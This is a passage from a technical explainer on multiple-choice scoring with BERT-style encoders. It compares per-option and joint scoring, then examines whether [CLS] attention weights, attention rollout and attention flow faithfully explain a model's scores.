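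### A controlled comparison

Stekel compared the two methods using encoders with 32 million parameters. The per-option version is BERT's multiple-choice method with an [OPT] marker in place of [CLS]. Both versions compute the score from an [OPT] marker with the same small output layer, so the experiment compares separate and joint encoding but does not test whether [CLS] is a better position than a marker.

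All versions trained on the same 150,000 questions, with three random seeds each. They started from a reranker, an encoder already trained to score query-document pairs. The main test was a sample of 13,358 requests from 37 benchmarks, scored by chance-corrected skill:

skill = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, 40% accuracy on questions with four options gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20.

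Per-option scoring puts each option in its own sequence, so the same questions fill more batches and produce about 3.25 times as many training steps. Because this would have favoured per-option scoring in a simple comparison, Stekel added two joint versions as controls. One used smaller batches to reach the same number of steps. The other kept the batch size and went through the questions about 3.25 times, which also roughly matched the computation.

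| Version | Training steps | Passes over the questions | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 2,112 | 1 | 0.180 |
| Joint, matched steps | about 6,860 | 1 | 0.187 |
| Joint, matched compute | about 6,860 | about 3.25 | 0.217 |
| Per-option | about 6,860 | 1 | 0.245 |

The difference between the last two rows is 0.028, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.042. More than half of the original 0.065 gap therefore came from the amount of training. The training is imperfectly matched, because the joint version repeated the same questions and some of its results show signs of overfitting. A joint version trained on 3.25 times as many different questions would be a stricter control and might close more of the gap.

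The remaining advantage also varies across benchmarks. Per-option scoring was better on 22 benchmarks and worse on 10, with a median gain of only 0.009. Without the two largest gains, the average gain falls to 0.015. If joint scoring worked less well on long lists of options, the advantage of per-option scoring should grow with the number of options, but it did not.

Per-option scoring also did better on two outside collections. On S1-Arena, which has 209 decision tasks, it was 3.1 points more accurate than the compute-matched joint version. On the 145 tasks whose sources were not in the training data, the difference was 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 3.1. On BTZSC, a collection of text-classification datasets, the gain was 7.0 points of macro-F1 overall and 2.5 on the four unseen datasets. The intervals for the unseen data included zero in both collections, so the experiment does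 not establish an advantage on new kinds of task.

### Why the starting model matters

Stekel then repeated the comparison, starting from the encoder as it was before reranker training. The table gives the skill on the main test, with compute matched.

| Starting model | Per-option | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Raw encoder | 0.214 | 0.226 |

When training starts from the raw encoder, the difference is −0.011 (interval −0.038 to 0.015), so per-option scoring no longer shows an advantage. Reranker training raised the per-option score by 0.031 but did not help the joint one, probably because a question with one option looks like the query-document pairs the reranker was trained on, while a list of options does not. Stekel did not test this explanation, and three seeds per version may be too few to detect a small advantage for either method.

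The amount of training data may matter more than the choice of method. Stekel's released joint model of the same size was trained on about five times as many different questions. It scored 0.305 on the main test, compared with 0.245 for the per-option version, although much of its extra data came from the sources behind those benchmarks. On the unseen S1-Arena tasks, the two were almost equal, at 43.0% and 42.8%.

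### What separate passes cost

Per-option scoring needed 5 to 13 times as many encoder passes per request as joint scoring, depending on the test set. The extra computation is greatest when many options share a long text. For a 1,000-token text and 77 four-token options, a joint scorer processes about 1,300 tokens, while a per-option scorer processes about 77,000 (77 × 1,004).

On a graphics processor, the median request took about the same time with per-option scoring (10.7 milliseconds) as with joint scoring (10.4). The mean was 59.0 milliseconds with per-option scoring and 13.7 with joint scoring, because a few long requests with many options took far longer when each option was scored separately. On an ordinary processor with 16 threads, per-option scoring doubled the median and raised the mean from 139 milliseconds to 3.7 seconds. A developer who measures only the median could miss how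 slow those long requests are.

### Sensitivity to the order of the options

A drawback of joint scoring is that the answer can depend on the order of the options. When Stekel shuffled the options of 3,841 questions, the six released joint models changed 12% to 23% of their answers, with the larger models changing fewer. This happened even though the models had been trained on shuffled options. Scoring each option separately changed no answers, because the input doesn't include the order of the options.

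When answers are scored together, their order can affect the scores because the encoder uses token positions to compute attention weights. Many layers in these models also limit attention to a window of 128 tokens, so in a long list the order determines which other options each option can attend to in those layers.

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found the same weakness in Laya, an open joint scorer based on ModernBERT-large. When 12 options were presented in 24 random orders, the released model changed its answer on 31% of questions. A copy they trained further with shuffled options changed its answer on 11%, and a variant with a parallel layout of the options never changed its answer. These percentages are not comparable with Stekel's, since more orderings give an answer more chances to change.

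A model's answers can be unstable without making it less accurate on average. When Khan and colleagues combined the answers from the 24 orderings by vote, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for the released model and fell by 0.1 for the retrained one. Many of the changes must therefore have cancelled out, with some orderings correcting answers and others making them wrong. Accuracy does not show this instability, which matters to anyone who relies on a single answer.

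### Calibration

In Stekel's experiment, the more accurate method was not always better calibrated. On the 37 benchmarks, the compute-matched joint version had a calibration error of 4.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the per-option version. On S1-Arena, Stekel used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The per-option version scored 0.584 and the joint version 0.672.

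The two measures can disagree because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Repeated training on the same questions may also have made the joint version overconfident on unseen tasks, and the released joint models were overconfident on such tasks too. Neither method therefore has a general advantage in calibration.

### Does the output layer matter?

Joint scorers differ in how they turn the final vectors into scores. Rastogi and Saravia tested whether this affects accuracy by training five output layers on the same left-to-right model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same data. The input always listed all options, so the experiment did not test per-option scoring.

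One of the smaller layers, with 0.5 million parameters, uses cosine similarity to compare the vector at the end of each option with the one at the end of the question. The largest layer has 27 million parameters and lets each option draw on the whole text again. All five layers scored between 81.3% and 82.0% on new examples from the 15 training sources. Replacing the underlying model with a version about seven times larger raised the cosine layer's accuracy by 4 points on those examples and by 11 points on five sources that were not in the training data.

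Each version had only one training run, so the small differences could be due to chance. The narrow range and the small gain from Ran and colleagues' comparison layer still suggest that performance depends mostly on the layers below the output layer, where the tokens attend to each other.

One output layer did stand out on the unseen sources. It labels the options with letters and scores each option by how strongly the model predicts its letter as the next one. On Belebele, a reading test with options labelled A to D, its accuracy was 76.1%, almost 10 points higher than the cosine layer's. When Rastogi and Saravia replaced the letters with symbols, its accuracy fell to 59.3%, below the cosine layer's. Much of its lead therefore came from what the model had learned about answer letters before this training. Its scores depend on the labels as well as on the answers.

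Rastogi and Saravia also found no benefit from starting with a reranker, which seems to contradict Stekel. But Rastogi and Saravia scored the options jointly in every version, and Stekel's joint version gained nothing from the reranker on the main test either. The two results are consistent if reranker training helps only when the input looks like a query-document pair.

### When the list of options changes

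The difference between two options' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them. When each option is scored separately, adding or removing other options doesn't change these two scores, so the odds stay the same. Economists and psychologists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. When the options are scored together, the difference still gives the log odds for any given list, but adding an option can change the scores and therefore the odds.

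In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how adding an option changes the odds between two others in Jev, a commercial model whose design is unpublished. They first listed only the right answer and its strongest rival, then added a third option. After correction for random variation between calls, the log odds between the first two typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even an option from an unrelated subject, with a probability of at most 0.1%, shifted the log odds by at least 0.20. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. In a smaller model that scores each option independently, the shift was only 0.01 to 0.03.

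The effect in Laya was sometimes larger. Each time Khan and colleagues doubled the number of options, the right answer's score rose relative to a fixed rival's by 0.24 to 2.07, depending on the model and the question set. When they used separate two-option questions to predict the results for a full list, their accuracy estimates were within 4.7 points, but their probability estimates were off by 9 to 23 points.

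Stable odds have a drawback when two options mean the same thing. Suppose per-option scoring gives "milk" 2.0 and "water" 1.5, so "milk" has a probability of 62%. Adding "some water", which also scores 1.5, lowers the probability of "milk" to 45%, although the list contains no new answer. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) explains that this happens because the softmax treats every option as a separate alternative. The paper proposes an output layer that estimates from the options' vectors how redundant they are and discounts duplicates.

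A joint scorer can learn to make some of this correction. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the rival to Jev's list, the right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. It would have fallen to about 0.49 if the odds had stayed fixed. So it is not always an error for an answer's score to depend on the other answers in the list.

Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. The ratios between the "yes" probabilities stayed almost constant when the list of options changed, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's normal choice did. This drop in accuracy is not evidence against BERT's per-option scoring, because BERT's softmax loss compares the options of a question during training.

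### Choosing a method and reading its scores

Per-option scoring is better when a suitable reranker is available, the texts are short and there are only a few options. It is also better when the decision must not depend on the order of the list, or when someone has to explain an individual score. Joint scoring suits long texts with many options, such as a catalogue of tools or a list of 100 customer requests, and applications that cannot tolerate occasional slow responses. Only joint scoring can handle options that refer to each other. Stekel's results give no reason to run a separate pass for each option if there is no reranker to start from.

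Whether the answers are scored separately or together also determines what a score describes. If "milk" is scored separately and gets 2.0, that score depends only on the question and that answer, so an explanation of it can leave out the other answers. An explanation of why "milk" won still has to include their scores. If the answers are scored together, a score of 2.0 depends on the question, the whole list and its order. The wording of another answer may explain the score, so anyone who reports it should also report the list. To check how much the order matters, an analyst can score the list in several random orders and report how often "milk" wins and the range of its probability.

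## Using [CLS] attention to explain a score

A common way to explain a classifier's score is to colour each input token by the attention weight that [CLS] gives it, usually in the last layer and averaged over the heads. If "drink" gets the darkest colour in the question about cats, the figure might be captioned "The model chose 'milk' because of 'drink'".

An explanation that highlights words is plausible if people would pick out the same words, and faithful if the model relied on them. Anyone who wants the reason for a score needs a faithful explanation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. A plot that highlights "drink" and "milk" looks sensible, but that is not evidence that the score depends on those words.

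Earlier sections gave two reasons to doubt explanations based on [CLS] attention: a large weight can go with a small contribution, and a position in a late layer no longer stands for one word. Very different weights can also sometimes produce the same score.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head's transformed vectors have only one number each, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) all give an output of 2. The middle token can have any weight from 0 to 1 without changing the output, as long as the other two tokens split the remaining weight equally.

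Brunner and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in real heads when the input is long enough. Let a be the row of weights that [CLS] gives out, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' transformed vectors, so that the head's output is aT. The proof looks for a change e that can be added to the weights without affecting the output:

1. The output stays the same if eT = 0.
2. Each transformed vector is computed from a value of 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows of T are independent. With n tokens, the changes that satisfy eT = 0 form a space of at least n − 64 dimensions.
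3. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the numbers in e must sum to 0. This condition removes at most one more dimension, which leaves at least n − 65.
4. The new weights must not be negative. A softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so any such change is allowed if it is small enough.

The space of harmless changes has at least 63 dimensions for 128 tokens and at least 447 for BERT's maximum of 512. These changes don't affect the head's output, so everything computed from it, including the score, also stays the same. The changes can be large, as in the three-token example, but a weight that is already close to zero can't be reduced much further.

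The proof does not cover short inputs. With 65 tokens or fewer, only one set of attention weights can normally produce the output. The nine-token question about cats is far below this limit, so the result matters mainly for questions that come with a passage.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split the weights a into two perpendicular parts, one of which gives zero when multiplied by T, and call the other part effective attention.

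In the three-token example, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 have an effective attention of about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which also gives an output of 2. The other two sets of weights have the same effective attention. The middle token has by far the largest ordinary weight but only the second-largest effective weight. Effective weights don't have to sum to 1, and some can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of attention.

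For inputs of up to 64 tokens, effective attention is normally the same as ordinary attention. Brunner and colleagues found that the correlation between the two in BERT-base falls as texts get longer. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, ordinary attention peaked on [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers, but effective attention showed neither peak. The absence of the [SEP] peak agrees with the evidence that attention to [SEP] is mostly a no-op.

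Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on BERT-base models fine-tuned for five language tasks. They looked at the last-layer weights from [CLS], which most plots show. With ordinary attention, [SEP] was among the two most prominent kinds of token on four of the five tasks. With effective attention, it lost that position on all but one task, and nouns, pronouns and verbs gained weight. The weight from [CLS] to itself hardly changed.

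The size of these changes is puzzling. One of the five tasks uses a paraphrase dataset whose sentence pairs averaged 58 tokens in Brunner and colleagues' sample, so the two kinds of attention should be the same for most pairs. Yet on that dataset, the share of attention maps dominated by vertical stripes, where one token receives weight from every position, fell from 32% to 13%. Padding, which brings short texts to a fixed length, may have enlarged the matrix and made the effect look larger.

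Effective attention is also only one of many sets of weights that give the same output, the one with the smallest sum of squares. It removes weight that cannot affect the output, but the remaining weights still don't measure how much each token contributes to it. Computing it requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT-base's 144 heads, and Sun and Marasović recommend using a subset of the data when speed matters.

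### Could the model produce the other weights?

The main objection to the proof is that a head's weights cannot take arbitrary values, because they are computed from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues left this step out. Each query and key has 64 numbers, so the matrix of query-key scores for all positions has a rank of at most 64. The head cannot produce alternative weights that need a matrix of higher rank.

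Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a one-layer encoder trained on film reviews. For each review in a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they built 1,000 alternative weight matrices that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative required a match matrix of full rank, so the head could not have produced any of them. But they built the alternatives from random combinations, and a random matrix nearly always has full rank. The test therefore shows that the head cannot produce most alternatives, but it leaves open whether the head can produce some. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider attention weights prone to being non-unique and unfit for interpretation.

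The rank limit is also less relevant to the usual [CLS] plot than it seems. It restricts the weights of all positions together, but only the [CLS] row affects the score in the last layer. For one row and one text, suitable keys could match the query to any desired degree, so the limit rules out no pattern of weights. But a trained model's keys are fixed for a given text, so only the 64 numbers in the query could vary. They would have to reproduce the 64 independent numbers in the output, which usually leaves no continuous range of alternative weights.

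The proof therefore shows that a head's output does not determine its weights in a long text, but not that the trained model could have used other weights. A model with different query and key matrices might use other weights, but those matrices would have to work for every text, and experiments are needed to find out whether such a model exists.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about whether attention weights explain a prediction in an older kind of network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of the LSTM's hidden vectors, and an output layer computes the prediction from that sum. Jain and Wallace required that, for the weights to be a faithful explanation,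 they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace found weak agreement between each text's attention weights and its gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a small change in a word. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on classifying posts as about hockey or baseball. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the weak agreement, because each hidden vector can contain information from every word, while the plot assigns its weight to one.

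To test the second requirement, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and found that the prediction often barely changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was a model that detects diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights changed the prediction for patients classified as diabetic. A few words in those records probably determine the prediction.

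Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. Such weights are unsurprising, since a film review averages 179 words and only one number has to be preserved. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

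They first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two news datasets, including the hockey and baseball posts, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. Shuffling weights that a model doesn't need reveals little about whether attention explains its predictions, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights separately for each text, but it worked. On one set of film reviews, the adversary's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

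They then tested whether the two sets of weights were equally informative. They gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context, and trained that model on the task. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
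| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four tasks. So trained attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, even though another model can reach the same predictions with different weights.

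Jain and Wallace differ from Wiegreffe and Pinter more over what an explanation must do than over the facts. Jain and Wallace want to know why the model made its prediction, and they don't accept an attention plot as the answer if other weights would work equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept a plausible explanation even if it isn't the only one. Both pairs agree that researchers looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" should hesitate to rely on attention. Jain and Wallace's stricter standard applies to any caption that gives the reason for a score.

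Later work questioned how much the adversaries prove. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an adversary has little freedom to find other patterns if it must also copy the original model's mistakes. It adds that very different weights could be a second valid explanation rather than a false one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and for judging whether one text follows from another, but could not get it to produce different weights. These tasks are closer to multiple choice than sentiment classification is. However, failing to find different weights does not prove that none exist.

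Both 2019 papers drew their conclusions mainly from recurrent networks with one attention layer, so their numbers do not apply to BERT. Those networks pass the whole prediction through one set of attention weights, while BERT has 144 sets and a residual connection around each layer's attention. But BERT's hidden vectors also already mix many words, which Jain and Wallace suspected was the cause.

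### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing the final [CLS] vector back through the layers to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the attention weights of all heads in each layer, then halve every weight and add 0.5 to each position's weight on itself to account for the residual connection.

Attention rollout treats these adjusted weights as proportions. It multiplies the weights along each route from [CLS] to an input token and adds up the results for all routes, which is the same as multiplying the layers' matrices. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, so a route can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows. It computes the largest total flow between [CLS] and each token.

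The earlier example with "drink" and "milk" shows the difference. After the adjustment, its weights are as follows.

| Layer | Position that gives the weight | To [CLS] | To "drink" | To "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [CLS] | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | "drink" | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 2 | [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The only route from the final [CLS] vector to "milk" passes through "drink". Rollout multiplies the two numbers on that route and gives "milk" 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, while flow takes the smaller one, 0.25. Two routes lead to "drink". Rollout adds their products, 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.29, and flow adds the smaller number from each route, 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45.

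| Method | [CLS] | "drink" | "milk" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention weights | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.40 |

The last-layer weights give no weight to "milk", while rollout and flow both do. Rollout's values are exactly right here, because the final vector in the example was 2.44c + 1.16d + 0.4m, and dividing these numbers by their sum, 4, gives 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10. But the example has one head, no normalisation, no feed-forward block and transformed vectors equal to the originals. Rollout assumes all of this, and none of it is true of BERT. Flow computes each token's maximum separately, so its values do not sum to 1 and cannot be used as shares. Flow is also much slower. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4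 for rollout.

### How well the three methods agree with other measures

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a task where the important word is known. A small encoder with six layers and a [CLS] token took the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", as input and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The answer depends on "key", while "cabinets" is a distraction. The model was right 96% of the time.

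They measured each token's importance by replacing that token alone with a marker for an unknown word and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention from [CLS], averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
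| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last-layer weights, which people usually plot, had a correlation of only 0.29. The standard deviation across sentences was 0.39, so for many sentences the plot ranked the tokens in roughly the wrong order. Rollout and flow did much better, at 0.71 and 0.70. When Abnar and Zuidema used gradients as the measure of importance, the correlations were closer together, at 0.46 for the last-layer weights, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

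The first-layer weights did almost as well as rollout over all six layers. In the first layer, each position still represents its own word, and the fixed [CLS] query can probably pick out nouns. That may be enough for this task, but not for one where a word's importance depends on its context.

The methods worked less well on sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema applied them to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on short film reviews. Over 100 reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With so few reviews, the differences between the methods could be due to chance. Rollout had reached 0.54 with gradients on verbs, so the change of measure does not explain the drop. A method that works well on one task can fail on another, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that all their methods rest on many simplifying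 assumptions.

A low correlation alone does not prove that attention explains a score poorly, because the measures attention is compared with are imperfect too. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* by Sarpong and Commey (2026) reports that six attribution methods often disagreed about the same prediction, with a median rank correlation below 0.5. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used an older and a newer BERT-based classifier, found similar disagreements, and examined how methods favour certain words or positions. Tests that change the input avoid part of this problem.

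### Tests on BERT since 2025

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared attribution methods on BERT-base models fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. Each method ranked each review's tokens by importance. The test then removed more and more tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell.

The first number in each table cell is for removing the most important tokens first, where higher is better. The second is for removing the least important tokens first, where lower is better. A random ranking would give about the same number both ways.

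| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.424 / 0.133 | 0.412 / 0.093 | 0.386 / 0.249 | 0.335 / 0.158 |
| Attention rollout | 0.327 / 0.166 | 0.282 / 0.130 | 0.329 / 0.373 | 0.339 / 0.126 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 / 0.078 | 0.470 / 0.063 | 0.461 / 0.205 | 0.644 / 0.119 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 / 0.058 | 0.687 / 0.048 | 0.654 / 0.147 | 0.738 / 0.047 |

Last-layer attention was clearly better than a random ranking on all four datasets, so it contains information about what the score depends on. Rollout was worse than last-layer attention on three of them, the opposite of Abnar and Zuidema's result on verbs. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, rollout's ranking was no better than a random one, and removing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. One possible reason is that rollout overstates how much positions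 mix in each layer, and this error can build up over 12 layers.

AttCAT and Contrast-CAT combine attention weights with hidden vectors and gradients. Contrast-CAT also subtracts the hidden vectors of texts that the model assigns to other classes, to remove features that the classes share. Part of its lead comes from creating several rankings for each text and discarding those that do badly in a deletion test much like the one in the evaluation. But AttCAT, an earlier method by other researchers, also beat both attention methods in every comparison.

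Han and colleagues then used each method to explain the other class. For last-layer attention and rollout, the rankings for the two classes were identical, with a correlation of 1.00. They had to be, because neither formula includes the output layer. A plot meant to show why a review is positive would therefore be identical to one meant to show why it is negative. For AttCAT and Contrast-CAT, which use gradients of the chosen class, the correlation was below 0.05.

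An attention weight therefore cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the score. For example, Vast and colleagues studied search models and found that one, based on MiniLM, seems to rely on signs that a document is not relevant. In such a model, a word that receives strong attention could lower the document's score.

Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients takes the output layer into account, but the results are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect biased news sentences and compared three methods with the words that trained annotators had highlighted. The gradient version of last-layer attention generally did well on the BERT models, although no method was best across all models. A method of the same kind did extremely badly in Han and colleagues' deletion test on Amazon reviews. Removing its top-ranked tokens first scored 0.054, while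 removing its lowest-ranked tokens first scored 0.707, so its ranking was nearly reversed. The important words may have received large negative values, in which case handling the sign differently would change the result. Agreement with annotators therefore does not guarantee a good result when tokens are removed.

Other recent work has the same limitation. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rollout often emphasised [CLS], punctuation and common words in a sentiment classifier, while a gradient-based method picked out words such as "wonderful". This result makes rollout's explanations less plausible, but it does not test what the model used. The emphasis on [CLS] is still unhelpful, because that token starts out the same for every text. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a small network learns to turn BERT's [CLS] attention patterns into the words that people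 would highlight. Its output could match human judgement even where the classifier relied on something else.

Developers can also train the attention to match human annotations. Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushed last-layer [CLS] attention towards the words that expert annotators had marked. Classification performance improved modestly for some models and fell slightly for others. After such training, a plot that agrees with the experts does so partly because the developer trained the model to match them.

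A weakness of deletion tests is that a text with missing words can be unlike anything the model saw in training. *ICE* (2026) tested left-to-right models both by deleting words and by replacing them with retrieved text. For one model and dataset, attention beat chance in 86% of comparisons when words were deleted but in only 43% when they were replaced. For another model on the same dataset, both figures were about 77%. Han and colleagues' results for attention might therefore change if words were removed in another way.

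### What an attention plot can be used for

An attention plot accurately shows how a head distributes its weight over positions, which is one step of the computation. The plot is useful for studying what a head does, provided that other evidence shows the head matters. Vast and colleagues first used gradients to find the heads that influence the score, then examined those heads' attention patterns. In the early and middle layers, these heads mostly connected identical words in the query and the document, and in the last layers they connected words with related meanings.

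Attention weights that are exactly zero are also informative. If a mask is supposed to stop the answer options from attending to each other, a plot can confirm that these weights are zero in every head. In a ModernBERT layer with local attention, the plot shows which tokens [CLS] cannot attend to directly. In both cases, information could still travel indirectly through other tokens.

The plot can suggest which words to test when explaining a particular score. Last-layer attention beat a random ranking on all four of Han and colleagues' datasets, so the highlighted words are a reasonable place to start. The analyst should also test words with small weights, because an important word may have reached [CLS] through another position. AttCAT's results suggest that, when gradients are available, a method combining them with hidden vectors gives a better shortlist.

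Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only alongside the assumptions behind it, and the same applies to an attention plot. Its caption should name the layer, say whether the weights come from one head or an average, and mention any processing such as rollout. Such a plot can show that [CLS] gives the position of "drink" 40% of its attention in layer 12, averaged over 12 heads. Showing that "drink" caused the model to select "milk" requires an experiment that changes "drink" and measures the score.

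## Comparing attention between answer options

Per-option scoring produces a separate attention map for each option. Even if each map accurately records its own pass, weights from different passes have no common scale, so comparing them is not a reliable way to see why one answer won. In the question about cats, suppose [CLS] gives "drink" a weight of 0.4 in the pass with "milk" and 0.2 in the pass with "petrol". The higher weight may not explain why "milk" scored higher.

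### Every pass has the same total

In each head, [CLS]'s attention weights sum to 1 in every pass, however good or bad the option is. The softmax depends only on the differences between matches, so adding the same amount to every match leaves the weights unchanged. In the earlier three-token example, matches of 0, 1.10 and 1.79 gave weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and matches of 5, 6.10 and 6.79 give the same weights. Every token in one pass could therefore match the [CLS] query far better than every token in another, and the two attention maps could still be identical.

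A word's weight can also differ between passes just because other tokens take a different share. Suppose the two [SEP] tokens together take 0.2 of the weight in the "milk" pass and 0.6 in the "petrol" pass, leaving 0.8 and 0.4 for the rest. If "drink" gets half of the remainder both times, its weights are 0.4 and 0.2.

Klein and Nabi avoided this problem in their pronoun puzzles because both candidates are in the same sentence. Within one head, the weights on "trophy" and "suitcase" are shares of the same total, so they are at least on the same scale.

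### Longer options

The number of tokens in an option changes the weights even if nothing else does. The table compares "milk" with "a bowl of fresh milk", assuming that every token matches the [CLS] query equally well and that each word is one token.

| | "milk" | "a bowl of fresh milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the pass | 9 | 13 |
| Weight on "drink" | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Total weight on the option | 0.11 | 0.38 |
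| Average weight per option token | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Adding up the attention weights on each option would favour the longer one, and averaging them would favour the shorter one, regardless of which answer is better.

Rare words cause the same problem because BERT splits them into pieces. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) adds up the weights of a word's pieces to get one weight per word. This is reasonable for a map of one text, but it means a word split into three pieces gets the sum of three weights.

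Dividing an option's total weight by its share of the tokens gives 1 for both options in the table, so this removes the effect of length when all tokens match equally well. In a real head, tokens match unequally, so the correction is only approximate.

### Equal attention, opposite scores

Because attention weights have no sign, two options can have identical attention and opposite scores.

Suppose [CLS] attends to two tokens in each option's pass, with a weight of 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. To keep the example simple, there is one attention head and no residual connection, normalisation or feed-forward block. A token's effect is the amount it would add to the score at a weight of 1, which is the dot product of its transformed vector with the output layer's vector w. The score is then the sum of each token's weight times its effect.

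| | Weight in both passes | Effect in A | Added to A's score | Effect in B | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | +2 | +1.4 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Second token | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Score | | | +1.1 | | −1.1 |

The attention maps are the same, but the scores differ by 2.2, which means odds of 9 to 1 for A, or a probability of 90% if there are only two options.

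Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier of almost this form. It has a single layer with several heads, and its output is a linear function of the values that [CLS] collects, averaged over the heads. They applied seven explanation methods to one prediction of a sentiment model. All seven gave the word "questionable" high importance, but only two marked its contribution as negative. One was LIME, which varies the words in the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, and the other was a method that multiplies each word's gradient by its input vector. Only the two attention methods, the average and the maximum over heads, ranked "popular" as the most important word.

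In BERT, a token's attention weight and its effect both come from the same hidden vector, so they are not independent. But in each head, the weights for [CLS] depend on each token's 768 numbers only through the dot product of that token's key with the [CLS] query. Tokens with very different value vectors can have the same dot product.

The residual connection is another reason two options can have equal attention but different scores. If their [CLS] vectors already differ when they enter the last layer, the difference can carry through to the scores even if that layer's attention is the same for both.

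### The rival is missing from the map

The "milk" pass contains none of the other options, so its attention map can at best help explain the score of "milk", not why that score was higher than the others.

In the next example, each token adds a known amount to the score.

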